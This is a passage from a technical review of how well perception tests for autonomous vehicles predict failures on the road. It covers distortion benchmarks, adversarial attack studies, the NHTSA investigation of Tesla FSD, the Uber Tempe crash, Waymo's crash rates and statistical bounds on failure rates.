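For the camera system, the steering error on recorded data had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the failure rate on the road (95% interval 0.46 to 0.64). But none of the five combinations of distortion and severity with the largest steering error on recorded data were among the five with the highest failure rates. For LiDAR, the share of detections lost on recorded data had a correlation of 0.40 with the failure rate (0.16 to 0.61), and two combinations ranked in the top five on both measures. Errors in the position of detected objects had no clear relation to failures (correlation 0.19).

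Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that offline results give only limited guidance about behaviour on the road. This seems right, but the two camera figures need careful interpretation. With about one run per combination, nearly every failure rate is 0% or 100%. More than 30 camera runs failed, so dozens of combinations would tie for first, and the top five depend on how the researchers broke the ties. The lack of overlap is therefore weak evidence. Because the outcome is pass or fail, the correlation could not exceed about 0.87 even if offline error separated passes from failures perfectly, so 0.56 is a stronger relationship than it appears.

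The individual results support this reading. Of the camera distortions tested on the road, the six with the largest average offline error all caused failures at three or more severity levels, and the eight with the smallest error caused none. Offline error was a much less reliable guide to failures for the 22 distortions in between, and the LiDAR results followed it even less closely. The table shows some of the sharpest contrasts. Steering error is the average squared difference from the model's output on undistorted images, in squared radians of steering-wheel angle.

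| Distortion | On recorded data | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: high-pass filter | error 0.10 | collision after 96% of the route |
| Camera: JPEG compression | error 0.35 | turned too sharply at three severity levels |
| Camera: histogram equalisation | error 0.65 | completed at highest severity, with very unsteady steering |
| Camera: raindrops | error 0.80 | completed at highest severity |
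| LiDAR: impulse noise | kept 96% of detections | failed at all three severity levels |
| LiDAR: fewer beams | kept 75% of detections | collision at two of three severity levels |
| LiDAR: random loss of points | kept 74% of detections | completed at highest severity |

The car reached the end of the route with artificial raindrops in its images. It collided when the images were put through a high-pass filter, which keeps sharp edges and suppresses smooth areas, even though the filter produced only an eighth of the raindrops' average error. The result also depended on the choice of route, because the filtered run would have counted as a success if the route had been 5% shorter.

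### Why average error can mislead

The average squared error ignores the order of the errors. Suppose a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres is travelling at 20 km/h, and a distortion turns its front wheels one degree too far to the left. If nothing corrects the error, the car is about 0.4 metres off its path after two seconds and 1.5 metres off after four, because under a constant steering error the sideways drift grows with the square of the distance travelled. If the error instead alternates between left and right every frame, at 30 frames a second, the average squared error is the same, but the car drifts only about a centimetre in four seconds.

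If the next image shows that the car is too far left, the model may steer back, so a large error can do little harm. But a small error can persist if the distortion hides the cue the model needs to correct it. The cutout distortion, which places black rectangles over the image, seems to have caused this kind of gradual failure. In the runs that later failed, the car was on average further from the normal path than in those that succeeded, even excluding the last five metres before each failure. With the high-pass filter, the car was no further off the path in the failed run than in the successful one until shortly before the collision, so accumulated error doesn't explain every failure.

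Averages also mix easy and difficult parts of the road. Failures on the street clustered at the start, at the bends in the middle, and at some of the parked cars. An average over 3,840 frames counts an error the same wherever it occurs, even though an error that is harmless on a straight stretch can put the car into a parked vehicle after a turn.

The largest steering error predicted the failure rate only about as well as the average error did, with a correlation of 0.55. Nearly all the camera distortions caused at least one error of more than a sixth of a turn of the steering wheel. One of these distortions, a change of white balance, had almost no effect on average, and the car still completed the route.

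For LiDAR, the problem is probably that detected objects briefly disappear. In the successful runs, the system detected vehicles within five metres in at least 94% of cases, but Lambertenghi and colleagues saw vehicles vanish and reappear between frames. The recording contains five point clouds a second. If a detector misses a parked car in 5 of 100 point clouds, its detection rate is 95% whether the misses are spread out or consecutive. An isolated miss lasts a fifth of a second, but five in a row last a second, during which the moving car travels 5.6 metres. The planner may start to steer the car into the apparently free space, or it may keep changing the path as the obstacle comes and goes. This explanation is the researchers' interpretation of what they saw, and they did not test it by removing detections in controlled patterns.

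Some of the mismatch may come from differences between the two stages that are unrelated to feedback. The recording covered the whole street on one cloudy day, while the road runs covered only parts of it on other days.

### Comparing driving models on recorded data

A similar gap appears when researchers compare driving models instead of distortions. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 variants of a driving model on recorded data and in a simulator. Two offline measures from earlier research had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the simulator's driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences. Giving more weight to errors in situations where the model was uncertain, which are rare but more likely to produce mistakes, raised the correlation to 0.69. The paper reports broadly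 similar results with a radio-controlled car but does not test the method on a full-sized vehicle.

How well offline results predict closed-loop driving depends heavily on the measure used. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compiled published results for driving models tested both offline and in closed loop. Among seven models, distance from a human driver's path did not significantly predict the closed-loop score (correlation −0.36). Among eight models, a score that checks whether the car avoids collisions, stays on the road and makes progress had a correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score. Even so, some models ranked differently in the two tests. One especially cautious model came third offline but fifth in closed loop, where it lost points for going too slowly.

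Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, and the correlation may not hold among similar models. Still, the correlation shows that offline tests can be informative when they measure something close to the driving task. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends treating offline scores as proxy evidence and adding at least one closed-loop test. It points out that offline measures can penalise a safe manoeuvre just because the recorded driver chose a different one, and that the other road users in a recording usually cannot react to the model's choices.

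### Closed-loop tests in simulators

Simulators allow closed-loop tests on many roads without risk to anyone. Lambertenghi and colleagues found 38 kinds of image distortion in the literature and kept 32 for their 2025 benchmark. They tested a lane-keeping model on ten tracks at five severity levels in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. Without distortion, the car completed every track in both.

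A distortion that was dangerous in one simulator was often less dangerous in the other. False colours reduced the success rate to 24% in Udacity but only to 82% in Donkey Car. With artificial snow, the rates were 30% and 96%. Increased contrast had the opposite pattern, with 90% in Udacity and 52% in Donkey Car. Across all the distortions, the correlation between the two simulators' success rates was only about 0.35. This is probably partly because Udacity simulates wheel friction, while Donkey Car calculates the vehicle's movement directly from the commands. Each simulator also used a separately trained copy of the driving model. A closed-loop result therefore depends on the simulated car and the particular network as well as on the distortion.

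The benchmark also included an offline test, in which a model labelled the pixels of computer-generated street scenes. Impulse noise reduced its score (intersection over union) from 0.66 to 0.41, although the lane-keeping car still completed 96% and 100% of its runs with the same noise. Increased contrast left the offline score at 0.66. The two models are different networks with different tasks, so this mismatch is not clean evidence about closed-loop driving, but it does mean that a distortion's effect on one perception task is a poor guide to its effect on another.

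Simulated failures can still be realistic. Tian, Ding and colleagues simulated sensor faults in Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system that combines cameras with LiDAR (*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2025). They tested each fault in 100 scenarios and counted a safety violation only if the system drove safely without the fault. Violations included collisions, running a red light and blocking other traffic.

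Tilting the LiDAR caused violations in an average of 95 scenarios, while tilting the camera caused them in fewer than one. Apollo relies on LiDAR for distances, so the camera could not make up for a misaligned point cloud. LiDAR could often make up for a slightly faulty camera, but not for severe blur or a cracked lens. Testing a camera model alone would therefore exaggerate the danger that milder camera faults pose to this vehicle.

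The researchers then recreated some of the violations with a real vehicle. They covered parts of the lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, tilted or moved the LiDAR, and shone a bright light at both sensors. The violation recurred in 60% of cases with the covered lens, in about 80% with the misplaced LiDAR and in 92% with the bright light. This is good evidence that the simulated failures were not just products of the simulator. But the researchers chose faults that had caused many violations, and used cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They did not repeat the scenarios that Apollo had passed in simulation, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real failures the simulator missed.

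### Adversarial errors in single frames

In adversarial tests, a large error in one frame often has no effect on the vehicle. *DeepManeuver* (von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum, 2023) gives several reasons. A steering system can turn the wheels only so far in a fraction of a second, and the next frame soon replaces a wrong command. The perturbation also tends to weaken as the car moves, because the camera then sees it from a position it was not designed for.

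Systems that detect objects have another safeguard, a tracker, which combines detections over time and can remember an object for a while after the detector loses it. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured how often published attacks hid a stop sign from a detector, then simulated the rest of the driving system with those detection rates. The attacks succeeded in about 45% of frames on average, but they never made the simulated car drive past a stop line, because the tracker had always registered the sign before the car reached its braking distance.

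If a detector misses a sign in half of all frames, and the errors are independent, it will miss the sign in ten consecutive frames only about once in a thousand attempts. But real errors are often not independent, because successive frames look alike. The simulation removed detections at random within each range of distances, so long gaps between detections were less likely than they may be on a road. As with the parked cars in the LiDAR tests, the length of a gap matters more than the average detection rate.

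Adversarial errors can still be dangerous despite these safeguards. Both studies found that perturbations designed for a moving vehicle caused dangerous behaviour much more often. A tester therefore cannot assume either that the rest of the system will compensate for a detector's errors or that every error will cause a crash.

Results from research models may also not carry over to production cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports tests of published attacks on the sign-recognition systems in commercial vehicles. The attacks worked in 2 of the 30 combinations tested (6.7%), compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Yet one function in one commercial system failed every time, so a low average across products does not mean that each one is safe.

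### Training on distorted images

The best evidence in favour of distortions comes from using them as training data. In the 2025 benchmark, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the lane-keeping model another round of training on distorted images. Its success rate rose from 14% to 57% in simulated fog, from 42% to 78% in rain and from 5% to 85% in the darkest overcast conditions. The extra images came from two new roads, which may partly explain the gains, since the success rate in normal conditions also rose, from 64% to 78%. However, the car's path became less steady in most conditions, and the researchers warned that the gains might not carry over to real roads.

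In a 2026 street test, the benefits of training on distorted images carried over to real driving. The researchers made one distorted copy of each training image, choosing the distortion and severity at random, and fine-tuned the steering network on the original and distorted images together. They then tested the original and fine-tuned networks on the whole 450-metre route in real conditions, with no artificial distortion. The table shows how many of three runs each network completed.

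| Real condition | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the four difficult conditions, the fine-tuned network completed all 12 runs and the original completed one. With the sun in its camera, the original network collided in every run, twice before completing 15% of the route. The fine-tuned network also stayed closer to the normal path in every condition, and its steering was steadier in all but the mud runs.

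The difference is far too large to be luck. The new network's reliability is less certain, since a network that failed in a fifth of its runs would still complete 12 in a row about 7% of the time. The experiment also lacked a control network with the same amount of extra training on undistorted images. Some of the benefit may therefore come from longer training, though probably not all of it.

Data that is useful for training may still be an inadequate test. With artificial raindrops added to the camera images, the original network completed its route at the highest severity level, but with real raindrops it failed in all three runs, after between 35% and 61% of the route. The artificial run used a shorter route on a different day, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a tester who relied on the artificial raindrops would have approved a network that could not cope with real ones. Artificial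 sun glare was a better warning, since it caused failures at the three highest severity levels.

An unrealistic distortion can improve training, and may work as well as an accurate one, because it only has to stop the network from relying on a fragile detail, such as the exact brightness of the kerb. A distortion used for testing, however, has to cause a failure when the real condition would cause one, and preferably only then. A test also provides no evidence about hazards it leaves out, though training data that leaves out most hazards can still be useful. Once a developer has trained a network on a set of distortions, a good score on those distortions is much weaker evidence of how it will perform in other conditions.

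It is unclear how far the street results apply to other vehicles. The researchers trained and tested the camera network on the same street, though in different seasons and with different parked cars. They used one car at low speed, and the camera network is tiny compared with current driving models. A larger model trained on more varied roads might cope with many of these distortions without fine-tuning, and so gain less from it. It might also fail in situations this street doesn't contain, such as a pedestrian stepping out at a junction.

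## What crashes and safety records of deployed vehicles show

Customers drive in conditions that researchers did not choose, so their crashes can reveal perception failures that testing missed. The most detailed public case involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. FSD uses only cameras to perceive the road.

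### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

On 17 October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation of FSD covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone.

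At first NHTSA described the possible defect broadly, as a failure to react properly to poor visibility. It later narrowed the description to FSD's "degradation detection system", which is meant to detect when the camera images are too degraded and warn the driver. Tesla developed this system in 2021, when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone.

By 18 March 2026, when the first stage of the investigation closed, the count had risen to nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that the agency had reviewed, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD failed to detect common conditions that were impairing its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers to the agency also revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.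 (NHTSA does not make that statement about all nine.)

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later and began work on an update to the degradation detection system the day after that report. Tesla's analysis was that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. "Affected" could mean anything from a slightly earlier alert to no crash at all. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

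NHTSA opened an engineering analysis on the day it closed the first stage. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes this as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. The analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles, including newer model years, and six more incidents that may be related. The agency's concern now extends to the system "both as originally deployed and later updated", according to the NHTSA document that opened the analysis.

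NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, listed 24 requests for Tesla to answer by 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about individual crashes, test results and design changes. By early December 2026, the agency had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

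An open investigation does not establish that a defect exists. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed a four-year preliminary evaluation covering 695,000 Teslas for unexpected braking because drivers had faced little demonstrated hazard. Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes also requires the distance driven. One of the July requests is for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would supply part of that data, but not the miles driven in fog or glare.

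### Common conditions that a distortion could imitate

Glare and fog are standard contextual perturbations, and airborne dust is a modest extension of fog. In the July letter, NHTSA calls all three "relatively common during vehicle operation". Testers could think of them without exploring an immense input space, so the Tesla crashes are not by themselves evidence that the space is too large to test. The crashes may even support contextual perturbation, since testers can use it to look for this weakness with little effort before a car goes on sale.

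No camera model can find the vehicle ahead once dust hides it completely, but that is when a driver relying on FSD most needs a warning. The test should therefore use gradually thicker dust, and a system should pass only if it alerts the driver while there is still time to stop.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary lorry, and dust hides everything more than 60 metres away. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 45 metres before braking. Braking at 7 metres per second squared then takes another 30²/(2 × 7) ≈ 64 metres, so the car needs about 109 metres to stop. An alert issued when the lorry becomes visible, two seconds before impact, would be too late, so the system has to react to the dust before there is any obstacle to detect.

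NHTSA's questions come closer to this kind of test than most benchmarks do. The agency asks for the maximum distance at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight, along with physical measures such as visibility range or fog density. An engineer can compare a detection distance in metres with a stopping distance, which isn't possible with a benchmark score at severity level 3.

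In the letter, NHTSA also asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the training, validation and test data for two versions of the degradation detection system. Tesla must report each version's thresholds and its counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms. These figures matter because a threshold that catches every patch of fog will probably also produce needless alerts and braking. NHTSA separately asks what Tesla did to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more misses. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Even a system that recognises poor visibility correctly can fail if the driver overlooks the alert.

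It is less certain that artificial fog would have exposed the problem, because the simple fog corruption predicted performance in real fog so poorly. No public record shows whether Tesla ran such tests on FSD, so the crashes could reflect a missing test, an unrealistic one, or a weakness that Tesla knew about and accepted.

Tesla has publicly relied on a different kind of coverage, the distance its cars drive. A post that NHTSA quotes in the letter says that Tesla's global fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or roughly 200 million miles a day. The post concludes that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare".

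So much driving provides a huge number of seed inputs, including rare ones that no test team would stage. But a recording helps only if the company finds it, labels it correctly and uses it. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged. The nine crashes under investigation also happened in fairly common conditions, so high mileage evidently did not guarantee good performance even in those conditions.

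### Scenes that no distortion would have produced

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 is a clearer example of what distorted recordings leave out. An automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the events. It is a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles.

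The car's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (about 70 km/h) and was roughly 110 metres away. Hard braking would have stopped it in about 30 metres. But the perception software never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and later briefly labelled her a bicycle.

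Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It repeatedly treated her as a stationary object or as traffic moving along the next lane, although she was walking steadily towards the car's path. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing. The software detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then delayed braking by one second. Uber had added this delay to avoid emergency manoeuvres after false alarms.

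The failure came from the interaction between an unusual-looking road user, an unstable label and prediction software that discarded the object's history each time the label changed. Darkening or blurring a recording of an empty road would not have revealed the problem, because neither change adds a person to the scene. The usual detection score might not have revealed it either. A detector that finds an object in nearly every frame but keeps changing its class loses some average precision, but the score does not reflect the loss of history in the prediction software. A closed-loop test with a person pushing a bicycle, in a simulator or on a closed track, could have exposed the failure.

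The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the safety operator's failure to monitor the road while looking at a mobile phone. It also criticised Uber's procedures for assessing risk and supervising operators. The perception failure created the danger, but an attentive operator could probably have prevented the death.

In May 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles because it could let them collide with chains, gates and similar barriers. Adding fog or noise to a recording of an open driveway does not test whether a model can detect a chain across it. Thin chains return few LiDAR points, so a perception failure is a plausible cause, though a planner that failed to avoid a correctly detected barrier would cause the same collision.

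An engineer could have included both a person pushing a bicycle and a chain across an entrance on a list of situations to test. These failures are therefore clearer evidence that distorting existing recordings has limits than that the input space is too large for any testing method. Crash investigations are a poor guide to how often unlisted hazards occur, because they examine individual events rather than a sample of ordinary driving.

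### Waymo's crash rates and human benchmarks

The safety record of driverless taxis is the best evidence against a pessimistic reading of these cases. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, compares Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers. It covers the miles Waymo's cars had driven with nobody at the wheel by the end of January 2025. The study takes Waymo's crashes from the company's mandatory reports to NHTSA and matches the human figures to the same places, road types and vehicle types.

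Per mile, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused any reported injury, an airbag deployment or a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions. The table gives the estimated reductions for those collisions.

| Outcome of a junction collision | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
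| Airbag deployment | 91% | 76% to 98% |

Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less common. Waymo's cars did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the eleven crash types the researchers examined.

Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers do, even though nobody has tested their perception models on more than a tiny fraction of possible inputs. A vehicle can evidently be safer than a human driver without near-complete test coverage of its input space.

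The researchers work for Waymo, which calls for some caution, although they used legally required crash reports. A more important limitation is that crash rates describe a whole system. Waymo's cars combine cameras, LiDAR and radar with detailed maps, and they operate only in selected areas. When one sensor misses an object, another may detect it, or the planner may already be driving cautiously. The low crash rate therefore doesn't measure the perception models' error rate or show which tests, including perturbation tests, made the cars safer.

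A fleet can also have a specific weakness despite an excellent average safety record. The software that could let a car hit a chain was in use for much of the period the study covers. Such collisions are too rare, and mostly too mild, to change the injury rate over tens of millions of miles. Deaths are also too rare for a firm comparison at this mileage. Waymo's results don't apply to FSD, which has different sensors, works on many more kinds of road and depends on a human to correct its mistakes.

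### What public crash records leave out

Outsiders can rarely reconstruct a perception failure from crash reports. A federal order of 2021 obliges manufacturers to report certain crashes in which driver assistance was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. The crash must have injured or killed someone or left a vehicle needing a tow. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, counts nearly 4,000 reports from Tesla, about 85% of the industry's total. (Lambert points out that Tesla's cars probably also drive more miles with driver assistance than any other maker's, so the number alone does not mean that they are more dangerous.)

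According to Lambert, Tesla redacts three things in nearly all of these reports: the account of what happened, the software version, and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area (its operational design domain). General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their accounts. Without the account, a reader can't tell a missed object from a planning error or a driver's mistake. The missing software version also prevents anyone outside the company and the regulator from checking whether an update reduced a particular kind of crash.

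Public records can leave it unclear whether a perception error contributed to a crash. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in which a Tesla with driver assistance engaged was stationary in a live traffic lane. A false detection, a technical fault or a driver who had stopped responding to alerts could each make a car stop there, but Tesla redacted the reasons. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports further deaths and raises the same question about how much the public can learn from redacted records.

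Even a confirmed report that the system was engaged does not establish that it caused the crash. For example, counting the death in one Tesla crash as a perception failure would be a mistake, because federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

Other perception failures never enter the records. If the cameras miss a pedestrian but the driver brakes in time, there is no crash to report. NHTSA believes that Tesla's labelling problems may have led to under-reporting of crashes in poor visibility during part of the period under investigation, so the nine known cases are probably an incomplete count. They also can't show what share of FSD's crashes poor visibility causes, because the agency was looking specifically for crashes in glare, fog and dust.

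The largest gap is in the companies' own test results. To judge whether tests on distorted recordings predict failures on the road, a researcher would need to know which distortions a company tried, how its models performed, and which crashes followed in the same conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla for many of these records, including all tests related to the alleged defect and any validation in poor visibility before and after it removed radar. Tesla may request confidential treatment for its answers, which would prevent independent researchers from making the comparison, though NHTSA still could.

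## Estimating failure rates and searching for likely failures

Waymo's record suggests that a vehicle can be safe without being tested on every possible input, if its failures are rare in the conditions it meets. Before the vehicle carries passengers, its developer needs to estimate how rare they are. In principle, a random sample of inputs is enough for this, if they are drawn in proportion to how often they occur on the road. A developer can also search for failures that are harmful and reasonably probable. This takes far fewer tests but doesn't by itself produce a failure rate.

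### Writing down the operating conditions

To sample in proportion, a tester needs a description of the driving that the vehicle is meant to do. The usual basis is ISO 34503, a standard in which ISO (2023), the International Organization for Standardization, lists the attributes that an ODD can specify. They form a tree with three main branches:

- scenery, such as lanes, signs, road surfaces and junctions
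- environmental conditions, such as wind, rain, snow, airborne particles and light
- dynamic elements, meaning other road users and the vehicle itself

*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) turns this tree into a file that a computer can check. Its example describes a Swedish road with right-hand traffic, clear markings and a lane 2.8 metres wide. The template accepts only widths between 2.7 and 3.2 metres, so the software would reject a typing error such as 28.

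They use a "restrictive" definition of the operational design domain (ODD), which includes only the conditions it lists. A "permissive" definition includes everything it does not exclude. If nobody thought of airborne dust, it is outside a restrictive ODD but inside a permissive one. ISO acknowledges that no practical definition covers everything a vehicle may meet where it operates, and calls for fallback manoeuvres when the vehicle leaves its ODD.

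Experts find it especially hard to write down how conditions affect one another. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) instead draws the boundary of an ODD around recorded data. Each recorded condition gets a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at that condition and falls with distance from it. A new condition belongs to the ODD if the functions' combined value there is above a threshold. Repeated recordings of one condition do not change the boundary, so the ODD does not show how often conditions occur.

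### Giving the conditions probabilities

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) adds the missing frequencies. Without them, the mix of cases in a test set can distort the measured accuracy. For example, a classifier that is right on 95% of cat pictures and 85% of dog pictures has an accuracy of 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. At Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, its accuracy is 90.7%. A t-way test set has the same problem, because it includes rare combinations as readily as common ones.

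Wiesbrock divides each attribute into classes, such as "weak wind" and "strong wind", and every combination of classes forms a cell. Because the probability of each cell can't be looked up, the tester enters how often each class occurs by itself, for example from weather statistics, and how the attributes depend on one another. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations.

Suppose that snow falls 5% of the time and that the temperature is low enough for snow 20% of the time. If the two were independent, 4% of the test cases would show snow in warm weather and only 1% would show snow in cold weather. Once the tester rules out warm snow, only one set of probabilities fits both frequencies:

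| | Cold | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 5% | 0% |
| No snow | 15% | 80% |

Many dependencies are looser than this. Temperature T roughly follows a curve F(t) over the time of day t, but not exactly. The algorithm therefore looks for the joint distribution that keeps temperatures as close as possible to the curve:

minimise the average of |T − F(t)|, with the separate frequencies of T and t fixed

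The tester can loosen the link with a noise setting, so that fog can still occasionally occur at midday. To produce a test, the program draws a cell according to its probability, picks exact values from the ranges in that cell, and passes them to a simulator.

Wiesbrock proposes splitting cells until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within each one, but concedes that testers can hardly do this systematically. Coarse cells are acceptable if the tests within each one are representative. They cause errors if the program picks values evenly from a range in which real values bunch together. For example, if a "fog" cell covers visibilities from 50 to 1,000 metres, an even draw produces visibility below 100 metres about as often as visibility between 900 and 950 metres, but the two may be far from equally common in reality.

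The worked model describes a railway and is only a sketch. It assumes even distributions for many attributes and does not account for drivers slowing down near a level crossing. Wiesbrock reports that even rough probability models did better than combinatorial test sets in earlier experiments, but leaves a detailed trial on a concrete AI system to future work. There is therefore little evidence yet that such a model can predict a failure rate in service.

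### Small domains and generic obstacles

The number of cells grows with every attribute. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, keep the number manageable by dividing an ODD into "micro-ODDs" and testing one at a time. In their example micro-ODD, a locomotive moves between two tracks of a Munich freight yard in sunny weather from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m.

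They also use a plain cube to represent every possible obstacle, because the locomotive has to stop for anything on its track and doesn't need to identify it. The cube's edge length ranges from 0.5 metres, the size of the smallest object the locomotive must detect, to 3 metres, roughly the size of a freight wagon.

Schäfer and Cichon ran 56 closed-loop tests in a simulator, combining eight situations with six cube sizes and a case with no cube. The locomotive's driving software, KaITrain, finds obstacles by grouping nearby LiDAR points, using a geometric rule rather than a learned model. With its default settings, it handled cubes smaller than 2 metres well, detected them only intermittently at about 2 metres, and did not detect cubes of 2.5 or 3 metres. A tester who assumed that larger obstacles are easier to detect, and tried only the smallest cube, would have missed this fault. The locomotive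 also stopped for cubes on a neighbouring track because its map described a curving 1.5-kilometre route with only 27 points.

A generic obstacle is a sensible way to cover unlisted objects, but a cube represents only solid, bulky ones, not a chain across a driveway. A learned detector might also react quite differently to a plain cube than to an overturned lorry.

### How many tests a failure rate requires

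If a system fails in a share p of independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a model passes 3,000 random test scenes without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the 56 runs in the freight yard had been a random sample and had all succeeded, they would have shown only that the rate was below about 5%. A single failure in n trials raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

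Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to miles. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated vehicle does no worse, its developer would need

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars that drove day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. More frequent events need much less driving:

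| Event | US rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | about 9 weeks |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | about 4 weeks |

These are best cases, since they assume the event never happens during the test. To estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, a developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, and the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles over 400 years.

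The 56.7 million miles in the Waymo study were enough to compare injuries, but they are only a fifth of the 275 million needed to assess the death rate. Tesla's fleet covers 275 million miles in less than a day and a half, according to the company. However, people drive or supervise those cars, so their death rate doesn't measure the automated system alone.

Developers also have other evidence before they start counting miles. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher argued in December 2025 that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to their existing confidence. Suppose that engineering analysis gives a 90% chance that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate and a 10% chance that it is ten times the human rate. After 27.5 million miles without a death, the chance that the car has the higher rate falls from 10% to about 0.6%. This takes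 only a tenth of Kalra and Paddock's mileage, but the result depends on the engineers being right to rule out every rate in between.

For a perception model, the countable event is usually a missed object, and most misses don't cause a crash. Let q be the chance that perception misses a hazard. Let a be the chance of a crash when perception works, and b the chance when it doesn't. The risk per hazard is then

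(1 − q)a + qb

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports simulations with q between one in a million and one in 10,000, in which the risk depended mainly on failures of the driving policy. For example, if a is 1 in 10,000 and b is 1 in 10, missed hazards add at most 1 in 100,000 to the risk for q in that range. But the detectors tested in real fog and darkness missed far more than one object in 10,000. If q were 1%, misses would add 1 in 1,000, ten times as much as all other failures combined.

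### What makes the estimate wrong

The 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent and drawn at random from the conditions of use, and that the system does not change. Few tests meet all these assumptions.

Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so they are not independent trials. nuScenes has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, which at 12 frames a second gives 240,000 frames per camera. If a model made no serious error in any of them, a tester who treated each frame as an independent trial would put the upper bound on its rate of serious errors at 1 in 80,000. If all the frames in a scene succeed or fail together, there are only 1,000 trials, and the bound is 3 in 1,000. The right figure lies between these two, and scenes recorded on the same day or in the same street raise it.

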